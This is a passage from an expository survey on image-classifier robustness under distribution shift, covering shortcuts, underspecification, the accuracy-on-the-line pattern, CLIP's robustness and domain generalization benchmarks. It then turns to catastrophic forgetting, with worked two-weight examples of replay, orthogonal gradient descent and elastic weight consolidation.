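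Larger learning rates, meaning larger steps, also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found this across many datasets and architectures. They traced the effect to confident mistakes on the exceptions. This fits the XOR analysis, because confident mistakes affect the weights most. The preference for shortcuts therefore depends partly on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons.

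### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, contrary to what both explanations so far predict. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may have learned different rules, and we can't distinguish them by their test scores.

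A linear classifier shows how this happens. Each gradient step changes its weights by a combination of the training inputs. If every training photo was taken in daylight, no combination of them points in the direction "darker", so training never changes the part of the weights that responds to darkness. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved that the final weights are the sum of two parts:

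final weights = (part fixed by the training data) + (part of the starting weights that the data never touch)

The second part has no effect on daytime photos, including those in a held-out test set. It can change the answers on night photos, and its effect there is random if the starting weights were random.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated photos. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, had the same problem. Across 30 copies,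 the standard deviation was 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on photos with greatly reduced contrast.

They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed, and tested them on photos from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had about equally accurate confidence estimates on the four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of those estimates differed markedly on the new one. A hospital could choose either copy based on the standard test results, but its choice would affect how reliable the confidence estimates were on the new camera.

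Underspecification explains the differences among copies of a model better than the loss they share. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 lost around 56 points on the pixelated photos, and changing the seed shifted that loss by only a few points either way. Changing only the seed may understate the effect of underspecification, since other procedures with the same accuracy on ordinary test data might produce models that differ more. Still, most of the loss must come from something the copies have in common.

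The spread also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, points out that two runs of the same model can differ significantly in a statistical test. It adds this variation to the usual calculation, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

### Where shortcuts sit in a network

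If a shortcut occupied one part of a network, developers could retrain or replace that part. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way by training different parts of the same network on different data. In one dataset, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of ordinary photos. The digits were random in the clean version, but in the skewed version they indicated the correct label in at least 127 of every 128 photos. Another dataset put birds on matching backgrounds, and a third linked hair colour with gender.

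ResNet-18, a small image network, had an error rate of 4.3% on clean test photos after fine-tuning on the clean photos with digits, and 25.3% after fine-tuning on the skewed version.

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six consecutive blocks of layers and built hybrids in which the early blocks learned from one version of the data and the later blocks from the other. They trained an ordinary network and a hybrid side by side from the same starting weights, copying the shared blocks across after every step. The later blocks could therefore adapt gradually to the early ones, as in normal training, and only the presence of the shortcut differed.

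They used the hybrids to measure two effects. "Encoding" is the extra error that skew-trained early blocks cause when the later blocks also learn from skewed data. It reflects how strongly the early blocks make the shortcut available to the rest of the network. "Forgetting" is the extra error that the same early blocks cause when the later blocks learn from clean data. It reflects how much useful information the early blocks have lost, and the term here does not refer to learning tasks in sequence. The table shows the percentage of the total rise in error that each additional block of ResNet-18 contributed.

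| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit in corner | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, gender | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, digit in corner | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, gender | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers, those nearer the input, mostly encode the shortcut, while deep layers mostly forget the real cues. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of their networks. "Shallow" is also relative, since the network encoded the simple-digit shortcut mainly in its middle blocks and the gender shortcut mainly in the fifth of six. The dataset and the architecture explained most of the variation in where encoding took place, so a remedy aimed at particular layers would have to vary with both.

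The forgetting figures can be read more hopefully, as evidence that most of the information about the real object reached the final layer but went unused there. This layer, block 6, turns the network's internal features into an answer. Training it alone on clean data removed 76.1% of the added error. Across all four architectures and the three datasets, the figure ranged from 67% to 88% when the shortcut was nearly perfect.

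These results come from pretrained networks, in which the first block hardly mattered. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks from scratch, the first block played some part in encoding. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classifiers, compares accuracy on recordings with familiar and unfamiliar pairings of sound and background noise. It also found a gap even when the classifier used only the first layer's output, and the gap reached about 10 points at the final layer.

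### What shortcuts do not explain

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, a definition that fits almost any failure under shift. Li, Gai and Zhang prove, under their own formal definition, that a shortcut exists for any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the term is that broad, it can be used to explain any failure but not to predict one. Here, "shortcut" has the narrower meaning of a cue whose relation to the answer changes, so attributing a given failure to a shortcut can turn out to be wrong.

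*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) corrects the long-held view that convolutional networks, then the most common type of image classifier, recognise objects by surface texture rather than shape. The evidence for that view came from pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The 2025 study instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately. It found that the networks depend mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods greatly reduce this dependence. Reliance on each cue also differed by field, with medical models leaning more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture.

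Some failures happen because the image no longer contains the evidence needed to classify it. If blur makes a stoat and a weasel look identical, no classifier can tell them apart from the picture, whichever cues it learned. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a November test of 23 open video models, glass occlusion lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1 points, defocus by 14.1, overexposure by 5.7 and errors in the video data by 4.4. Glass occlusion was the most harmful for all 23 models. This agreement suggests that the cause lies largely in the images.

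Lost detail is probably not the whole cause either, because the mild glass blur in VLM-RobustBench may leave enough detail for a person to answer. Testing people on the same damaged images would help show how much of the error comes from missing detail and how much from the model's failure to use the detail that remains.

Other failures involve inputs unlike anything in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these from failures caused by biased data. If most training photos show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, a later set with the pattern reversed contains nothing new, since the training set already included a few outdoor cats. A classifier that fails on the later set has learned a misleading association between animal and setting. A classifier trained only on daytime photos can fail on night photos without having learned any misleading association, because night photos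 are new to it.

Experiments with artificial changes to ImageNet compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on data like their training data. When a coloured tint indicated the label in training but not in testing, pretraining gave almost no extra protection. Pretraining helped substantially when the test photos were upside down or had a tint that the training photos lacked. This matches the formula for a linear classifier, in which a better starting point changes the answers only for inputs outside the range of the training data.

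Engstrom and colleagues found that the photos in ImageNetV2 are less recognisable than the originals. This is a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 than a shortcut or an unfamiliar kind of input, neither of which fits well. The new photos look much like the old ones, and the best of 55 pretrained models scored only 1.8 points higher on them than its accuracy on the original test set would predict.

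In hair-colour classification, correcting bias in the training data mattered more than the amount of data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photos of women from CelebA and edited a copy of each to switch the hair between blond and non-blond, so that only hair colour distinguished the two classes. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but needed far more of them to reach similar accuracy.

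A single shift can involve both problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, and scored each by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. Starting from a pretrained model improved this accuracy, and so did retraining the final layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and using them together corrected most of the errors in both sets.

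## What accuracy on a fixed test set predicts about shifted data

In comparisons of large numbers of real models, those with higher scores on a fixed test set have usually done better on shifted data too, often by a predictable amount. This is despite shortcuts and underspecification, which both suggest that such scores are a poor guide to performance on shifted data. In the fox and badger example, the classifier with the better original score was much worse in the new valley.

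### A line through thousands of models

The broadest evidence for this pattern comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell close to a line:

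Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
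|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten categories | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. A network trained on a small part of CIFAR-10, for example, did worse on both test sets, by amounts that fit the line. The bound from Ben-David and collaborators does not predict this, because it guarantees similar accuracy only when the two datasets are similar. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on one test set predicted accuracy on the other even when the two accuracies were far apart.

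They offer a simplified model of how such a line could arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a linear classifier uses, so moving the centres hardly affects its accuracy. Every linear classifier then falls near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 80% in distribution should score about 72% after the shift, and one that scores 90% about 82%.

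The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. This is not the case when a shortcut stops working, because the shift then changes a feature the models rely on.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, models that scored 95% on hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. The camera-trap results fit a line less closely when they split the original data into training and test sets differently. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. This supports their simplified model, which predicts a line only when the shift preserves the overall pattern of variation in the data.

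A high R² is also weak evidence about models with nearly equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' near-identical copies of ResNet-50. A line fitted to models ranging from very weak to very strong can be accurate overall and still give no help in choosing among the top few.

### Robustness beyond the line

If better models usually do better on shifted data, a rise in shifted accuracy does not prove that a technique has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed effective robustness:

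effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The curve β gives the accuracy on shifted data expected of an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on shifted data minus this expected accuracy. For example, suppose a model scores 80% in distribution and 75% on shifted data, where the curve predicts 68%. Its effective robustness is 7 points, although it still loses 5 points under the shift.

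A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse on the original test. Taori and colleagues guard against this with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a model. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. On a test that counts a model's worst answer across a run of similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their accuracy on that test was, on average, 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without adversarial training.

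The study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were artificial alterations such as blur, but seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered images from other sources. Most techniques for improving robustness did not improve it on the natural shifts, and success on artificial alterations at best weakly predicted success on natural shifts.

Training on more varied data was the main exception, though its benefits were small and unreliable. Training on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 gave one network 2.1 points of effective robustness, and training on a billion Instagram images gave several networks 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below the curve.

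Larger models can also seem more robust than they are. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, found that larger models lost less accuracy. Within the DeiT3 family, this advantage disappeared after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy, and the remaining correlation between size and accuracy on shifted data was −0.36.

### Why CLIP stood out

CLIP learns by matching web images with their captions. It can classify a photo by comparing it with a short description of each category, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy was about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with a drop of about 12 points for most models trained on ImageNet. It also did unusually well on several other natural shifts.

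CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to give matching images and captions similar representations.

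To isolate the effect of captions on CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one network on the photos and text using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same photos. On most natural shifts, both networks followed the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted data, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Giving the first network CLIP's pretrained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted data beyond what its original test accuracy predicts.

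A further experiment removed nearly all the language from training on about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, a dataset on which CLIP's method produces robust models. A network first learned from the photos alone, then was trained as a classifier on the 11% of photos whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

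Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data leaves a model on the same line, which counts against training set size as an explanation for CLIP's robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no robustness, and changing the prompts increased effective robustness only by reducing accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

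The experiments are stronger evidence that captions do not explain the robustness than that image variety does. The robust models had learned from a wider range of images, but they had also not been trained on ImageNet, the reference point for measuring their robustness. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, accuracy dropped less than usual between the original CIFAR-10 test set and a rebuilt one. A model that has never seen the reference data cannot have learned its quirks. The same effect may explain part of CLIP's advantage, which would fit the finding that fine-tuning tends to reduce effective robustness.

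### When the shifted data are no longer new

A sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photos, but it may not be for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes sample contamination, in which copies of the test images appear in the training data, from domain contamination, in which the training data contain different images of the same type. Earlier researchers had removed the copies from the training data and found that CLIP still did well.

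The 2024 study tested for domain contamination by training a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. It used the classifier to extract 57 million natural images from LAION-400M, a large web collection, after removing duplicates. A CLIP model trained only on these did significantly worse on renditions. CLIP's accuracy on sketches and paintings therefore depends heavily on similar images in its training data. This explains less of its accuracy on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photos.

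Retraining a large model without every suspect type of image usually takes too much compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two substitutes in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. In one, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then scored 33 other datasets by how much their images and category names differed from ImageNet's. CLIP tended to do worse on datasets that differed more, with a correlation of −0.76.

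They also trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a collection that includes sketches, paintings and clip art, by making its internal representations of those images hard to distinguish from random noise. Its accuracy on the sketches was then 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model given the same additional training without the forgetting step. Accuracy on ImageNet was also 3.2 points lower, so the forgetting step affected more than the intended types of image, and the resulting model only roughly approximates one that never saw them.

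The weights of smaller pretrained models may also carry information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretraining. Familiarity with the relevant kind of image is an advantage when choosing a model. But it makes effective robustness a less reliable predictor of performance on new kinds of data, because the score does not distinguish a model that handles unfamiliar shifts from one that was pretrained on similar data.

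### When the line fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues' exceptions turned out to be common. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 pretrained networks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. Scores on the shifted data rose linearly with scores on the original data for only some pairs. For others, models with almost equal original scores differed widely on the shifted data, all the models did badly on the shifted data, or the two scores had no clear relation.

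The experiments never showed a trend in which higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on the original data was the best predictor from a single dataset, ahead of measures such as resistance to artificial corruption. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset was an even better predictor. A conservation group with photos from two new valleys would therefore learn more about how well its model would do in a third by testing on one of those two than by refining its original test.

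Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies' choice of models hid cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on the original data rises. They repeatedly retrained only the final layer of ten networks pretrained on the Camelyon17 tissue images, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. This inverse relationship disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Those versions had nearly equal accuracy on the familiar hospitals but scattered accuracy on the new one, the pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

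Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data fell as in-distribution accuracy rose on four of five further datasets, including one where models classify scientific abstracts by subject and are tested on abstracts from a different period. The two accuracies can therefore rise together across many models but move in opposite directions while a single model trains. Someone who stops training at the highest in-distribution accuracy may discard a version that does better on shifted data.

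Mislabelled data can make the reversal much stronger. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region partly predicted the label, and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

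Their explanation concerns nuisance features, details of the input that are irrelevant to the right answer. A network can memorise a mislabelled photo only by using something particular to it, so fitting more wrong labels makes the network sensitive to more nuisance features. This may do little harm while those features vary as they did in training. If a shift moves many of them in an unfavourable direction, their small effects add up. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the chance of an error on an affected example is at least

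1 − e^(−Γ)

where Γ increases with the number of nuisance features in use, provided that the classifier's margins are small and the shift tends to push against its weights. In their simulations, more training data always improved in-distribution accuracy, but with noisy labels it reduced shifted accuracy. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, however, and on a coloured version of the handwritten digits the relation stayed positive when noise was low.

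Models with higher accuracy on the original test set can do better on shifted data overall but worse on some of the shifted examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for large groups of such examples. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, and used one set of models to find each group and another to check it.

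On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the shifted data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 in a group of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total. On camera-trap photos from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 in a group of 1,000 photos, about a sixth of the total. PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had only a small group with a negative correlation.

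The search is designed to find negative correlations, so a group's size does not show how often a randomly chosen population would reverse the ranking. But neither chance nor difficulty easily explains the result, because randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation and groups of the hardest images had a correlation near zero. The X-ray group also had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A hospital that treats many such patients could choose the model with the best overall score and get worse results for them than with a lower-scoring model.

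Vision-language models used without fine-tuning still showed positive correlations on these groups. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call this robustness, because the models may have been trained on all of the public images or on neither set.

### Special training methods against ordinary training

Domain generalization means training a model to work in settings absent from its training data, usually by training it on examples from several known settings. Many methods train the network to represent images from all the known settings in similar ways, in the hope that it will ignore features specific to each one. The baseline is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization.

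Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that published comparisons used inconsistent datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. They built DomainBed, a seven-dataset benchmark, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them by accuracy on the shifted data uses information the method is supposed to lack, but choosing by in-distribution accuracy can miss the best model if higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy on the shifted data.

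The tests may be part of the explanation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks do not include the harmful changes in shortcuts that special methods are meant to handle. On such a benchmark, ordinary training would do well and accuracy on shifted data would follow a rising line when plotted against accuracy on the original test set, even if the same models would fail when a shortcut is reversed.

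Another possibility is that the methods discard too much information. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, show that when a representation must look the same in every setting, each added setting adds a constraint, so the information it can keep about the right answer cannot increase. A cue that works in three settings out of four would have to be discarded. Their method requires similarity only within groups of settings, and they report consistent gains over strong baselines on DomainBed.

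Broader comparisons in 2026 are generally less favourable. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall, and several did significantly worse in one of its two main settings. In that setting, the most competitive alternative gained 0.8 points on average, which was not significant, but about 2 points on two of the networks. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed's lesson by running its own baseline under matched conditions instead of using published scores.

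The largest of these comparisons covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares eight specialized methods with ordinary training across 7,402 trained networks. The table gives average accuracy in the new setting; the action tasks use video and sound. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained directly on data from that setting.

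| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of recorded speech | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal and stress that no method is best everywhere. MBCD, the best method in the table for kitchen actions, came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. But some of the gains were more than marginal. Another method, MOOSA, improved average accuracy over ordinary training by 1.0 to 8.3 points in all ten comparisons where models were trained on several settings. These are accuracies on shifted data, so some of the gain may come from better learning in general rather than greater effective robustness.

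Training on data from the new setting helped much more than special methods did. On motor faults, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 30 points, whereas the best special method raised it by 8.

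## How training on new data overwrites earlier learning

Training a network on data from a new setting changes weights that the old setting also depends on. In a 1989 study, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. Its score on the first set fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth, according to a review by French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*.

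People also forget old material when they learn something that conflicts with it, but only gradually. Researchers had known that new learning disturbs old learning in networks, but mostly assumed the effect was mild. French attributes the forgetting in networks to the single set of weights that all the facts share. This sharing also allows a network to generalize, so removing it would impair generalization.

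### How learning one task changes the answers to another

Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on an example from task B, with input x_B and target y_B. Write f(x) for the network's output and g(x) for the gradient of that output, which lists how much f(x) changes per unit change in each weight. If the penalty is half the squared error, one gradient step of size η changes the weights by

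Δw = −η (f(x_B) − y_B) g(x_B)

For a small step, the output on an old input x_A changes by about g(x_A)·Δw, which is

Δf(x_A) ≈ −η (f(x_B) − y_B) × g(x_A)·g(x_B)

The last factor is the overlap between the two gradients, computed by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. It is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights. The factor in brackets is the error that remains on B. An old answer therefore changes only if the network still has some error on B and the gradients overlap. French made much the same point in an earlier workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, writing that forgetting is worst when internal representations overlap heavily and the error on the new material is large.

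Overlap can also help. The 2018 paper *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* compares the gradients of the two examples' penalties instead of their outputs. It defines transfer as a positive dot product between the gradients, which means that learning one example improves performance on the other, and interference as a negative one, which means that performance on the other gets worse.

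*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied the second task in steps, from a copy of the first to its exact opposite. When the tasks were identical, their penalty gradients pointed the same way, and training on the second task either caused no forgetting or slightly improved performance on the first. Forgetting was greatest when the tasks had opposite targets for the same inputs and their gradients pointed in opposite directions.

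This seems to contradict *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020), which concludes that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. The results differ because the studies measure different things. Doan and colleagues use output gradients, which do not depend on the targets, and they count any change in the old outputs as forgetting. High alignment in their sense means that training on B can change the answers to A substantially, but the targets determine whether that change does harm.

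Their result applies to whole training runs, but only for networks whose weights change so little that the output gradients stay constant. Under that assumption, forgetting depends on the overlap and on how much error the network still has on the new task, as in the single step above. A new task that the network already solves causes no forgetting, and a later task can reverse forgetting caused by an earlier one.

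### A model with two weights

A minimal example is a model with output f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Training from zero raises both weights equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5).

Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The output on B starts at 0.5, so training lowers w₁ to 0. It does not change w₂, because the second input is zero. The weights end at (0, 0.5), and the output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

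Yet the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. The forgetting came from the path that training took. The error on B doesn't depend on w₂, so training on B alone lowers w₁ without raising w₂ to compensate.

Replay supplies the missing signal by mixing old examples into the new training. From (0, 0.5), training on A again until its output is correct adds 0.25 to each weight, giving (0.25, 0.75). Training on B then gives (0, 0.75), and a second round of A then B gives (0, 0.875). Each round halves the remaining error on A, so the weights converge to (0, 1).

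Another remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, stores output gradients from old examples and removes any component along them from each new update. Here the plain update for B lies along (1, 0). Removing its component along A's gradient, (1, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5). The model can then lower w₁ only by raising w₂ by the same amount, so it moves straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) without changing its answer to A.

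A related method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), stores old examples and uses the gradients of their penalties to correct updates on new tasks. When task A is perfectly learned, its penalty gradient is zero, so GEM would not protect A during the first step on task B. Doan and colleagues note this weakness in a variant of GEM, where well-learned tasks have the least influence on the correction.

These remedies work here because some set of weights solves both tasks. If B instead required an output of 0 for the input (1, 1), which would be a case of concept shift, no weights could satisfy both tasks, and a network that replayed A equally often would settle on an output of 0.5.

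*Affect and Effect* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise emotions from brain recordings, one person after another. The weight changes needed for successive people conflicted, even when a penalty limited how far important weights could move.

### Where the gradient account falls short

The formula above describes a small step along the current gradient, but most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that also uses a decaying average of past gradients. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained three small language models to label the sentiment of texts and then the topics of news stories. In 13 training runs, they separated the effect of the current gradient from that of the stored average.

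In every case, the stored average of gradients lowered the probability of the old answers over the course of training, while the current gradient partly raised it again. Most of the harm came from older gradients of the new task, and recent ones tended to preserve the old answers. The overlap with the current gradient alone would therefore have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Small steps can also add up to a large change that a local estimate misses. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small weight changes in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters affected the models' preference for the right answer on each of a set of facts. The measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on them failed. In the smallest model, forgetting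 a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest on which they had validated the estimates. Gradient overlap explains how interference starts better than it predicts which facts the model will have forgotten by the end of training.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to protect an old task without keeping its data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to task A:

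L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, w* is the set of weights after training on task A, λ sets how strongly to protect the old task, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. Each added term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

The importance values come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a solution, each value approximates how sharply the loss on task A curves as its weight changes while the others stay fixed.

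In the two-weight model, both importance values are 1. With λ = 1, training on B minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5). The output on A is 0.75 instead of 1, and the output on B is 0.25 instead of 0, so the compromise solves neither task. Changing λ doesn't help, because w₂ stays at 0.5 for any λ above zero and the two errors always add up to 0.5.

The trouble is that EWC treats the weights separately, whereas the answer to A depends on their sum. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the two weights since A. The true penalty on A is

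½(d₁ + d₂)² = ½d₁² + ½d₂² + d₁d₂

The diagonal version keeps the first two terms and drops the interaction term, d₁d₂. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) means d₁ = −0.5 and d₂ = 0.5. The true penalty for that move is zero, but the diagonal version gives 0.25. If the interaction term were restored, training on B would reach (0, 1).

Keeping every interaction between weights is impractical for a large network because the full matrix has an entry for each pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the diagonal has only a million. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted the diagonal approximation so that computation would grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

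*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shufflings. An equal penalty on changes to every weight preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks while keeping high accuracy on the old ones. A later replication with the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), used shuffled and rotated digits. It again found much less forgetting than under plain training, with slightly worse learning of new tasks.

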